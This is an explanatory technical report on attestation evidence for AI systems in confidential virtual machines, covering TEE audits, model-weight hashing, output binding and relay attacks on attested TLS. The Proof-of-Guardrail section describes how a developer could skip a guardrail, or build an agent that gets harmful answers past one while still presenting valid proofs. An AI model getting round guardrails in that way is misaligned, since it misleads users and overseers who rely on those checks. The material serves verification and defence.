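Hess and colleagues audited WhatsApp's Private Inference and found 28 issues, 8 of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* draws four lessons from the audit. Each concerns a case in which the app could have accepted a validly signed report from an unsafe system.

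Meta's virtual machine read configuration files from a disk that the host supplied, and the measurement did not cover that disk. One file set variables for a program with full privileges, so someone who controlled the host could have used it to run other code inside the virtual machine without changing the measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables and restricts the length and characters of their values.

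The host also supplied tables that describe the virtual machine's hardware to its operating system, and the launch measurement did not cover these either. The tables can contain instructions that the operating system runs at startup, and the auditors showed that a false table could change the virtual machine's memory. Meta wrote a new startup program that compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

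The app required a minimum firmware version, but it read the version from the attestation report, where the firmware supplies it, instead of from AMD's certificate. An attacker with old, compromised firmware could therefore have passed it off as current. The app now checks the version numbers in the certificate.

The report contained no nonce from the app, so the app could not tell whether the report was fresh. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could have copied its report and connection key, then used them repeatedly on an unprotected machine. Each report now includes a random number from the new connection, and the app checks that it matches.

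A reviewer can find the last two faults in an archived report by reading the firmware version from the certificate and seeing that the nonce is missing. Unmeasured input is harder to detect, because a report from an altered machine can match one from a sound machine in every field. By the lemma of Zhao and colleagues, the claim is then undecidable from the report alone, so the reviewer has to examine the software to find out which files and tables it accepts from the host.

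Trail of Bits says negative testing, which checks whether a system rejects bad input, could have caught many of the issues. A reviewer can test a vendor's verifier the same way. If it accepts a report with debugging enabled or an old nonce, its past approvals are poor evidence.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved 4, and left 8 open, all of them low-severity or informational. It resolved 6 of the 8 high-severity issues and partly resolved the other 2. One was that the app could not confirm that a processor belonged to Meta, and the other was that outsiders could not rebuild the software to check its measurement. The audit covered one system at one time, but Trail of Bits expects other systems of this kind to have similar flaws.

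Suppose the vendor produces an AMD report for the €48,000 payment, containing a nonce that the customer's software issued at 09:30 on 14 May. If the report passes every check, it supports the claim that a genuine confidential virtual machine was running at that time with debugging off. If nobody outside the vendor recorded the nonce, the vendor could have saved the report on an earlier day, so the report can't show whether such a machine was running on 14 May.

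## Identifying the code and the model behind a measurement

A matching measurement doesn't show what the software does. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that the worth of a match depends on where the reference value came from.

If the source code is public and others can rebuild the program exactly, a verifier can compute the reference value without the maker's help. If only the finished program is public, the verifier can still hash it, but has to study machine code to learn what it does. If the program is also secret, the maker supplies the reference value. In a dispute with the maker, a match then shows only that the measurement from the maker's machine equals the value the maker supplied.

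### From source code to reference value

The chain starts with one exact version of the source code, which a reviewer can read. Some makers sign a firmware binary but don't publish its source. Outsiders can then check who released the binary, but can't easily tell what it does. They depend on the maker for that, however good the rest of the evidence is.

Reproducible builds let people check whether the program that the machine loaded came from a given source. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same program, bit for bit. Anyone can then repeat the build, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report, without trusting the maker's build machine.

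Few makers of attested software let outsiders connect a measurement to source code. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments, most of them on Intel's older SGX technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. For 88 of them, the makers did not provide both the source code and something to compare a build with. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced 7 measurements from public instructions and 3 more with the developers' help. In total, they could not connect the measurements of 105 deployments (91%) to source code.

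Rebuilds often failed for mundane reasons. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework gave the right measurement only after the developers revealed the name of the folder they had compiled it in. Two other products generate a new certificate during every build, and the measurement covers the certificate, so no two builds match. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and usually means that the claim about the code can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

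When a reviewer can't repeat the build, signed build provenance can partly replace it. SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, defines what such a record contains. The record can travel in an in-toto statement, a standard format that ties a description of the build to the hash of the finished program. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires provenance, which helps to catch mistakes.
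- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which protects against tampering during the build.

Version 1.2 of the specification added a separate track for the source code, as SLSA explains in its list of changes.

Signed provenance is only a statement by whoever runs the build platform. An intruder on that platform could insert a backdoor during compilation and leave the source clean. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) addresses this by running the build in a confidential virtual machine. The machine writes the provenance and puts a hash of it in the report data of an attestation report, so the processor's signature also covers the provenance. A verifier can check that signature and compare a few hashes without repeating the build.

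This moves the problem to the build machine, which has its own measurement. Kettle's developers made the build machine's image reproducible, so a reviewer can rebuild that one image instead of every program built on it. Arko and Asad, whose company develops Kettle, say the evidence covers where software came from, not what it was intended to do. Kettle will accurately document a program's build even if the source contains a backdoor.

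### Public logs of approved images

A customer with a sound reference value still can't tell whether other customers received the same one. An operator could build a special image for one target and supply a matching reference value. A public log makes this harder. The operator must publish the hash of every approved image in the log, and customers' software rejects any image that isn't listed there.

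The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes a log of software image hashes kept by Cloudflare, an outside company. Before Meta deploys an image, it sends the hash to Cloudflare, which adds a time-stamped entry and returns a signature. The WhatsApp app connects only to servers that can show this signature. Meta could still approve a malicious image, but doing so would leave a public record.

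Meta notes that Cloudflare's log is a simple list, so users rely on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Many public logs instead use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or changed an entry. Meta also promises to give eligible researchers the compiled programs, which they can inspect and match to the log, but this still doesn't link the programs to their source code.

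If a vendor logged a reference value before the disputed run, it can't have chosen that value afterwards to fit the attestation report. Without a log or another dated copy, the customer has to rely on the vendor's claim that the release was the approved one at the time. The reviewer should also check whether the approval was still in force. Meta's approvals expire after weeks for the base image and after months for models, and Meta can withdraw one earlier through a revocation list.

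### How model weights enter the evidence

A launch measurement can identify the server software without identifying the model. A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set during training. Many deployments leave the weights out of the launch measurement and read them from disk later.

There are practical reasons to measure the model separately from the software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Attestable Audits* that a protected environment on Amazon's cloud could need memory several times the size of its image, so they had to load the weights after startup. Software and models also change at different times. Meta releases a new base image every week but updates its models irregularly, and separate measurements let it change one without the other.

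One way to include a model's weights in the attestation evidence, as Bicakci proposes, is to cover them in the launch measurement. Instead of the whole model, the image can contain the weights' expected hash and startup code that loads only a file matching that hash. The launch measurement then identifies the model indirectly, because a different expected hash would change the measurement.

Measured software can also hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in the attestation report or in a register that software can only extend. Imamura describes this for a secret model behind an open-source server. The verifier trusts this hash because it has checked the code that computed it. That code has to hash the same copy of the weights that it uses. If it hashes a file on disk and later reads the file again, the host could swap the file in between. *Laminator* (2024), a system for attesting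 facts about machine-learning models, avoids this by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory.

Model developers can also sign a manifest, a list of a model's files and their hashes. In the format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, one signature covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers). Nvidia signs its model versions in this format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents a software library that could sign a model automatically when a developer saves it after training.

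A manifest identifies the files that make up version 4.2 and who published them, but it doesn't show whether a particular machine loaded them. To show that, the measured software has to check the files against the manifest and report which manifest it used. The report is needed because software that accepts any model with the developer's valid signature would also accept version 4.1.

### Prompts, adapters and sampling settings

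A system with the right weights can still behave differently from the approved one. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, changes a model's behaviour while the main weights file stays the same. A system prompt contains standing instructions, such as a limit on payments, and someone could remove that limit without changing the hash of the weights. The evidence should therefore include hashes of the adapter, the tokenizer and the prompt.

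*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines the evidence for a single answer as hashes of the question, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer, plus a GPU attestation if a GPU was used. This definition doesn't separately list the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word. A reviewer would have to find them in the measured software or ask for a hash of them.

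Rerunning a disputed request is also a risky way to test a vendor's claim, because the answer can differ by chance even if the vendor hasn't changed the model. Schnabl and colleagues gave the same compressed model the same type of multiple-choice test on three machine set-ups. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the small differences to random sampling.

Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The quantised copy has a different hash from the original and may perform differently. In the same tests, the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, although it also ran with a different context size. Schnabl and colleagues propose quantising the model in a protected environment and publishing an attestation report that contains both hashes, which would prove that the quantised copy came from the original. Whether a quantised copy of version 4.2 still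 counts as "unmodified" depends on how the claim is worded.

### Proving which rules ran without publishing them

A vendor may have good reasons to keep its model and prompts secret. In Bicakci's example, a public agency uses a model to score grant proposals, and applicants who could read the scoring rules could tailor their proposals to the model rather than to scientific merit. But an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency used the rules it had adopted.

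In the proposed design, the agency signs a reference manifest when it adopts its policy and puts the manifest in a public log. The manifest contains hashes of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the server software. For each application, the protected environment produces a signed record with its measurements, the hash of the input and the output. An appeal board can compare the measurements with the manifest without seeing the model or the rules. If the hashes match, the agency used the configuration it had committed to.

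Somebody still has to make sure the manifest describes the approved policy. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps the manifest itself, and recommends an independent custodian. The proposal is a design with no prototype or measurements.

Hashes also conceal short texts less well than long ones. Imamura assumes that the secret material is too varied to guess. That is true of a file of weights but may not be true of a one-line prompt with a payment limit, since an outsider could hash likely versions until one matched. Adding a long secret random number to the text before hashing it prevents this.

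### Attesting a property

Customers often care more about a model's other properties than about its identity. They may want to know that it passed a safety test or that its developer trained it on a certain dataset. Property attestation provides evidence for such claims. Measured software runs the test or the training in a protected environment, and the attestation report ties the result to hashes of all the inputs.

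Schnabl and colleagues designed a procedure for a model developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The auditor sends these to a protected environment in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the weights. Neither sees the other's material.
3. Measured software hashes the material, runs the test and obtains a score.
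4. It publishes an attestation report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, the server hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if they differ from the audited ones.

The prototype ran a quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, on an Amazon Nitro Enclave without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio between the ordinary machine and the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with confidential computing could cut the overhead to about 5 times.

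In *PAL\*M*, which builds on *Laminator*, Chantasantitam and colleagues combined an Intel TDX virtual machine with such a GPU, an Nvidia H100, and attested training, fine-tuning, quantisation, test scores and conversations. They compared running times with those of the same protected machine without property attestation, so the figures leave out the time that the protection itself adds.

| Task with Llama-3.1-8B | Without property attestation | With it |
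|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test, data in protected memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes |
| Multiple-choice test, data on disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes |
| Conversation test with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Single-prompt test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

Hashing the 15 GB model accounts for most of the extra time in the last two rows. It takes about 27 seconds, however many prompts follow. At that rate, a 500 GB model would take about 15 minutes. The delay is tolerable when a server starts but not for every request.

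Data on disk takes longer because the host could change it during the run. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the hashes, using arithmetic modulo a large prime number:

dataset hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

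Here dᵢ is the record at position i, and h turns it into a number. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so reading the whole dataset in any order gives the same hash. Including the position exposes a host that substitutes one record for another. Hashing takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, which adds little to training time but slows simple tasks considerably. Computing one statistic over a large collection of books took 577 minutes with hashing and 332 without it.

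*PAL\*M* doesn't protect against physical attacks on the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, and they leave training across many machines to later work, but the largest commercial models exceed both limits.

### An audited model and a good model

The attestation report for a test is equally valid whether the model does well or badly. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, the protected model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases on one benchmark. People still have to judge whether that rate is acceptable and whether the benchmark resembles the model's real work. A good score on general-knowledge questions, for instance, is weak evidence that a purchasing agent will pay the right supplier.

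Imamura extends the approach to secret source code. One attestation report ties the hash of the source to the measurement of the program built from it, and another ties the same hash to the findings of an automated audit. A verifier who never sees the source can conclude that the findings apply to the running program if the machine reports the measurement in the first report and both reports contain the same source hash and build settings. Imamura's prototype covers only the audit step, running a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script.

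The meaning of "passed" varies with the audit. A formal proof can establish that a program has a particular property under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that those inputs caused no failure. The developer also chooses which audit reports to hand over. It could run twenty audits and disclose only the three with good results, and those three reports would still be genuine. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

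Suppose the vendor logged hashes of version 4.2's weights, adapter and system prompt before 14 May, and the attestation report for the €48,000 payment contains the same hashes. If the reviewer has also rebuilt the server software from its source, the matching hashes support the claim that the machine had loaded version 4.2 unmodified. If the report covers only the software that started the machine, the reviewer can't use it to confirm or refute the claim about the model.

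## Tying an output to the attested machine

A genuine attestation report can accompany a genuine output that came from a different machine or run. Suppose a vendor runs version 4.2 of an AI system in a confidential virtual machine and an altered copy on an ordinary server. The ordinary server answers a customer's request, and the vendor sends the answer with a report from the confidential virtual machine. The report passes every check because it accurately describes the confidential virtual machine. The same mismatch can occur on a single machine if the vendor attaches a report from one run to an output from another.

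The attested machine can show that an output came from it by putting a hash of the output in its attestation report, or by tying the report to the encrypted connection that delivers the output.

### Hashing the output into the report

To bind an output, the measured software uses the report field that it can fill itself, such as REPORT_DATA in an AMD report. It computes

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the input and r is the response, and requests a report with d in that field. The platform's signature then covers both the software's measurement and d. After the usual checks on the report, someone who has the input and the response hashes them and compares the result with d. A change to either text breaks the match.

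The hardware doesn't interpret d, so the link between x and r depends on the measured code. If the code can request a report only by taking in an input, producing a response and hashing the two, then a report with that code's measurement must come from a run that turned x into r. But if the code will also hash any text the operator supplies, the operator can get a valid report for a response the code never produced. So a reviewer has to read the source code to find out what can request a report, and with what contents.

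The hash also doesn't show when the run happened. A vendor could make a payment from an unprotected server, then feed the same request to the attested machine until it issued the same instruction. The resulting report would be valid. The customer can prevent this by requiring the report to arrive with the output and by recording when both arrive. A unique order number or a nonce in the input also stops the vendor from using one report for two identical payments.

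### Installed software and executed software

A report about installed software gives no guarantee about what the device computes afterwards, as Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI*. They contrast it with proof of execution, which shows that a particular function ran to completion and what it produced. The general procedure has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge and specifies which function to run, with an input if the function needs one.
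2. The device runs the function. A trusted part of the device monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes.
3. If the function finishes, the trusted part signs a proof that covers the challenge, the function's code, the point where execution began, the input and the output.
4. The verifier accepts the output only if the proof matches what it asked for and what it received.

VECODI applies this to AI models on the cheap microcontrollers found in sensors and cameras. Its proofs are meant to expose fabricated results and results from a different device, a different model or an unfinished run. On a test board, it added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to the running time. It does not cover physical attacks, and a flaw in the inference code could still corrupt a result.

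The hardware behind a confidential virtual machine doesn't supervise individual functions in this way, so after launch the measured software has to report accurately what it ran. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running software may be able to hash a response they chose and get a valid report for it. Output binding in a confidential virtual machine is therefore good evidence of execution only if the measured software is sound.

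### Proof-of-Guardrail: design and results

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs, actions or answers, like the payment filter in the dispute. A developer could advertise a guardrail and then skip it or run a weaker version, and remote users could not tell. To address this problem, Jin, Duan and colleagues built an agent that can prove its guardrail ran, which they describe in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

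The measurement covers the open-source guardrail but not the developer's agent, which loads later and stays private. Inside the protected environment, the agent can reach a language model only through a local server, which applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. The hash d ties each report to one input and response.

Jin and colleagues ran the system in a Nitro Enclave on Amazon's cloud, using the open-source agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 as its model. Nitro reports trace back to Amazon rather than to a chip manufacturer, so the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key.

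They simulated three kinds of tampering, and the checks caught every attempt:

- After a change to a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement didn't match in 10 out of 10 trials.
- After a change to a random byte of the attestation report, the signature was invalid in 100 out of 100 trials.
- After a change to the response, the hash didn't match in 100 out of 100 trials.

These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but they did not include an attack on the enclave or an attempt to get a false response hashed from inside.

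Jin and colleagues measured the delay with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | In the enclave | On an ordinary machine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to the same prompts | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
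| Response to the same prompts | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Response times varied widely between prompts, so the percentages are rough. Producing each attestation report took another 98 milliseconds, and a user could verify one in about 5 milliseconds. These delays would hardly matter for a purchasing agent that makes a few payments a day.

An enclave has to hold its whole operating system and all its software in memory, so this one needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. The monthly cost is roughly $140 instead of $7.50, which is still small for a company whose agent makes payments of €48,000.

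Jin and colleagues also deployed the agent as a chatbot on Telegram. In one conversation, a user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a newly launched cryptocurrency token and requests an attested answer. The agent advises against investing and adds a short summary stating that the protected environment has verified the response. The model wrote that summary, so it proves nothing. The evidence is the full attestation report, which the local server attaches directly, but only when the user requests it with a special command.

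The chatbot version leaves the input out of the hash, so its report shows that the agent gave a particular answer but not which question prompted it. In a payment dispute, the same omission would make it impossible to tell from the report which order led to an instruction.

### Proof of execution and safety

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety, because a guardrail can run exactly as promised and still make mistakes. An unsafe answer could therefore come with a valid proof. In their experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements, but 29% of the statements it flagged were true.

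A dishonest developer can also study the guardrail's source code and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. The code has to be open because users need to see it to know what the measurement stands for. For example, a financial news agent could mislead its users while presenting a valid proof for each answer.

The unmeasured agent is another risk, because it may bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts and other material that can't be executed. They also recommend that users insist on guardrails that the wider community has tested, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

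### Calls to an outside model

The language model in these experiments ran outside the enclave. The measured program sent its requests to outside services over the internet and obtained Llama Guard's verdicts the same way, through OpenRouter. The attestation report can show that the program sent each request and how it handled the reply, but not how the outside service produced that reply.

The measured program can confirm that it reached the genuine outside service by accepting only a certificate that its developers specified in advance. It still can't show which model the service ran, or whether the service changed the model or its settings. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust the service. If the service supplies the guardrail's verdicts, the attestation report proves only that the program requested a verdict and acted on it.

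The same problem could arise in the payment dispute. If the vendor's agent runs in the confidential virtual machine but calls a model elsewhere, an output-bound report can support the claim about the agent's code. The claim that version 4.2 produced the decision needs separate evidence, such as an attestation report from the model's own server or, where practical, a repeat of the computation.

### Attestation during a TLS handshake

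Many systems use attestation when a connection opens instead of hashing each output into a report. They assume that whatever arrives over the connection comes from the attested machine. The connection normally uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a random number and a temporary public value, gˣ, and the server replies with its own, gʸ. Each side combines the other's public value with its own secret, x or y, to obtain the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't compute. Both derive encryption keys from it, some for the rest of the handshake and others for the data that follows. The server also sends a certificate and signs the handshake with the matching private key.

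In attested TLS, the server's certificate contains an attestation report. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how this worked in Cocos AI, a platform they help develop for running AI jobs in confidential virtual machines:

1. The client sends a new 64-byte nonce in its first message.
2. The protected machine generates a new key pair and requests an attestation report containing SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce).
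3. The machine puts the report in a certificate for that public key and sends it to the client.
4. The client checks the report, recomputes the hash and completes the handshake.

The report shows that the attested machine generated the key in the certificate. But the connection's encryption depends on gˣ and gʸ, and the report contains neither of them. This gap makes a relay attack possible:

1. An attacker who controls the host intercepts the client's first message and forwards the nonce to the genuine machine.
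2. The genuine machine returns a certificate with a new, valid report.
3. The attacker steals the private key that belongs to the certificate.
4. The attacker sends the client the genuine certificate with a gʸ of their own, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The client's checks all succeed, and it starts sending data that the attacker can read.

The client wrongly concludes that the software described in the report is at the other end of its connection. It might send confidential documents to an unprotected machine, or accept an unknown model's answer as the attested model's output.

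Stealing the key is hard because the attacker has to break the protected environment's isolation, for example through physical access or a side channel (information that leaks through timing or other effects of the hardware). Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection, so the attacker would also have to steal it while the client waits. But a system's operator controls its host and often has physical access to it, so a customer in a dispute with the operator can't dismiss the possibility that the key was stolen.

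A nonce doesn't prevent a relay attack. The nonce that Meta added after the WhatsApp audit stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but in a relay the attacker passes the nonce to a genuine machine and receives a new report that contains it.

### Seven bindings and three levels

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examine seven ways of binding an attestation report to a TLS connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. For each binding, they asked whether it tied the report to:

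- the shared secret gˣʸ (level 1);
- the client's key for the handshake messages (level 2);
- the client's key for the data sent afterwards (level 3).

Each level implies the ones before it. Only level 3 ties the report to the key that protects the client's actual data. None of the seven bindings reached level 3, and all of them allowed relay attacks.

| Contents of the report's data field | Systems listed as using it | Highest level reached |
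|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed | None |
| Early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| Server's public key | None listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI and an industry test implementation | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft IETF protocol, since withdrawn | 1 |

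An early exporter is a value computed from the connection's secrets partway through the handshake. It works better than a nonce or a public key, both of which an attacker can see, because it depends on the secret that the two ends share.

A relay attack doesn't require stealing a key when the report contains only a nonce. Slides by Sardar (2026) show an attacker forwarding the nonce to a genuine machine and passing back its report. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) acknowledges that the attacker also needs the server's private key if the report covers the matching public key. A reviewer should therefore check what a report contains before deciding how much a relay attack weakens it.

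The analysis concerns models of the protocols and doesn't show that anyone has used a relay attack against a customer. But the research conference ESORICS accepted the underlying paper, and Sardar and colleagues report that other IETF participants reproduced the findings, some by building their own models and a working demonstration.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, analyses diversion, an attack related to relay but distinct from it. A client may check that a server runs approved software without checking which server it is. If the measurement doesn't cover the server's name, an attacker can divert the connection to a different data centre, according to slides from the software conference FOSDEM (2026). Preventing diversion doesn't prevent relay, and the seven bindings failed in a model where diversion was already fixed.

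### Affected products and the vendors' responses

This flaw is most often identified as CVE-2026-33697. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists one product, Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to the entry, the flaw affects both AMD and Intel machines, and a redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix it. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

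Sardar and colleagues apply the same number to Meta's Private Processing, and press reports have followed them. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as affected. The official entry lists neither product, but that doesn't mean they are safe, because the flaw is in a design that several products share.

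The developers of Cocos AI accepted the findings in February 2026. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that an attacker still can't forge a report without the hardware's signing key, and that their protocol is secure as long as the connection's private key stays in the protected environment. They concede that a design shouldn't depend on that one assumption. They planned to adopt a stronger binding and then look into attestation after the handshake.

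Other organisations responded in July. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, declared its test implementation vulnerable and archived it. The IETF draft in the table was withdrawn the next day, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory for Contrast, with a severity of 7.4 out of 10.

Privasys, which makes software for confidential virtual machines, acknowledged in July that CVE-2026-33697 applied to two of its TLS libraries. In October, a more serious flaw of the same kind, with a severity score of 9.1, became public in another Privasys product. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) explains that the product's attestation reports contained a hash of the public key and the client's nonce but nothing from the active TLS session. An attacker with the private key could therefore relay a genuine report onto another connection. Privasys fixed the flaw in new versions.

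Meta's position is less clear. Sardar and colleagues' August list of vendor acknowledgements has no entry for Meta. The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper describes a report that contains hashes of the server's public key and of a bundle that includes the client's nonce. This is stronger than the nonce-only binding in the table, because an attacker would also have to steal a private key. Meta says that matching the public key ties the report to the session, but this is true only while the private key remains secret. The report data Meta describes includes no value derived from the session's encryption keys.

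Sardar also argues that Meta's nonce doesn't establish freshness, because it is the TLS handshake's own random number and not a separate one for attestation. But the WhatsApp app checks that the number matches, so a report saved from an earlier connection should fail that check.

### Proposed repairs

Sardar and colleagues designed a stronger binding for use during the handshake that reaches level 2 by changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. They doubt that any design can reach level 3 during the handshake alone without extra assumptions, and urge developers to attest after the handshake instead. By then both sides have their final keys, and the report can include a value derived from the finished connection. A genuine machine that isn't at the other end of that connection would put a different value in its report.

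Miladinovic and colleagues note that when attestation happens after the handshake, the connection is carrying data before the client knows whether it can trust the server. The client therefore has to withhold anything confidential until it has checked the attestation report.

The IETF's SEAT working group is considering how to combine attestation with TLS. By late August 2026, its participants had written competing drafts, none of which was a standard. In one, known as expat, attestation happens only after the handshake. In two others, early-attestation and FACTS, it happens during the handshake and can be repeated later. Sardar and colleagues found that both are vulnerable to relay attacks during the handshake. They concede that attesting again later may prevent the attack in early-attestation, but argue that attesting during the handshake then adds only complexity.

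Sardar also co-wrote the expat draft, so other researchers should check the comparison. The researchers believe that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3, but they have not yet published a proof.

A different repair binds the report to the server's temporary value. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which puts this hash in the evidence:

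b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

Here Y is the server's value gʸ, and the group is the mathematical setting the two sides agreed on. The client computes the same hash from the Y it received. If an attacker substitutes their own Y, the hashes won't match, even if the attacker has stolen the certificate key. TLSLatch also attests a value only if that value belongs to an active TLS connection on the protected machine. It requires no changes to the application or its TLS library.

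This binding uses no shared secret, and Sardar and colleagues object to the early-attestation draft for that reason. The binding's security depends on showing that the protected machine generated Y and kept the matching secret. An attacker who could also steal that secret could still read the connection.

### Which binding helps in a dispute

A secure connection protects the customer's data and lets the customer know which software is answering, but it is less useful for convincing someone else later. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the keys that protect its data, so a customer could fabricate a recording of what the server sent. An arbitrator can't rule this out from the recording alone.

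With output binding, the platform's signature covers the hash of the input and response, so anyone with the two texts and the report can check the match months later. An attacker who relays a response between machines can't alter it without breaking the match. Output binding doesn't keep the response confidential, so a system that needs both privacy and lasting evidence should bind its reports to both the connection and the outputs.

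For the €48,000 payment, the reviewer should hash the agent's input together with the instruction the bank received, and compare the result with the hash in the attestation report. If the hashes match and the report reached the customer with the instruction, the evidence supports the claim that the attested software issued the instruction. If the report contains only a nonce and a public key, it can't show whether the software did, because another machine could have sent the instruction.

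## Establishing where the system ran

An attestation report identifies a processor and the software it loaded, but not where the processor is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains that the report shows a connection ends in a trusted execution environment on genuine hardware, but gives no details about the surroundings. The same processor would produce an equally valid report in a guarded data centre in Frankfurt or a garage in another country.

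The server's location also affects how much a customer can trust the rest of the report. Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against someone who can attach equipment to the server's memory. Intel (2025) therefore advises people who rely on attestation to find out how physically secure the machine is.

### Chip, custody and country

The statement that a system "ran in Frankfurt" can involve three separate claims:

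- **Chip:** the report came from one particular processor. An AMD report contains a chip identifier, and the certificate behind an Intel report contains a similar one.
- **Custody:** a named company had physical control of that processor. Evidence for this has to come from the company or from someone who inspected the machine.
- **Country:** the processor was in Germany at the time. This needs a statement of place from someone who knows, or a physical measurement.

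Proof that a system ran on a particular cloud company's processor doesn't establish which country it ran in, because a large cloud company has processors in many countries. Proof that the processor is in Germany doesn't establish who owns it either.

If the vendor owns the server, its statement about custody has no independent support. A cloud company that rents the server to the vendor is a better witness. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, because a cloud company would lose more from a tampering scandal than it could gain by tampering. This is plausible for a company with thousands of customers, but less so for a small host that depends on one of the parties.

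### Custody evidence from Google Cloud, Azure and AWS

The survey *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared the large cloud companies in mid-2026. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments. The survey found no signed statement from Google confirming custody of Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP machines. Google signed the reference values for its virtual machines' firmware, but it also published the firmware, so anyone could run it on their own server and get a similar report.

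Google now offers a check for its Intel machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two parts:

1. The customer takes the host machine's identifier from the certificate behind the Intel report and looks it up in Google's public registry. The record gives the machine's region or zone and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
2. The customer hashes the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number, and compares the result with an owner field in the report. Google fills in this field when it starts the virtual machine.

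The customer needs both the owner field and the registry. Another operator could put the same hash in the owner field on its own server, so the field is useful only if the registry shows that the host is Google's. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the check to its verification tools.

The registry record is weaker evidence in a later dispute. Google's guide describes no signature on it, so an arbitrator can't tell whether a saved copy is genuine. The example record gives the region "us-central1" and a date in February 2026, so it doesn't show where the machine was during a run in May. A customer who expects a dispute should ask an outside party to download and time-stamp the record close to the run.

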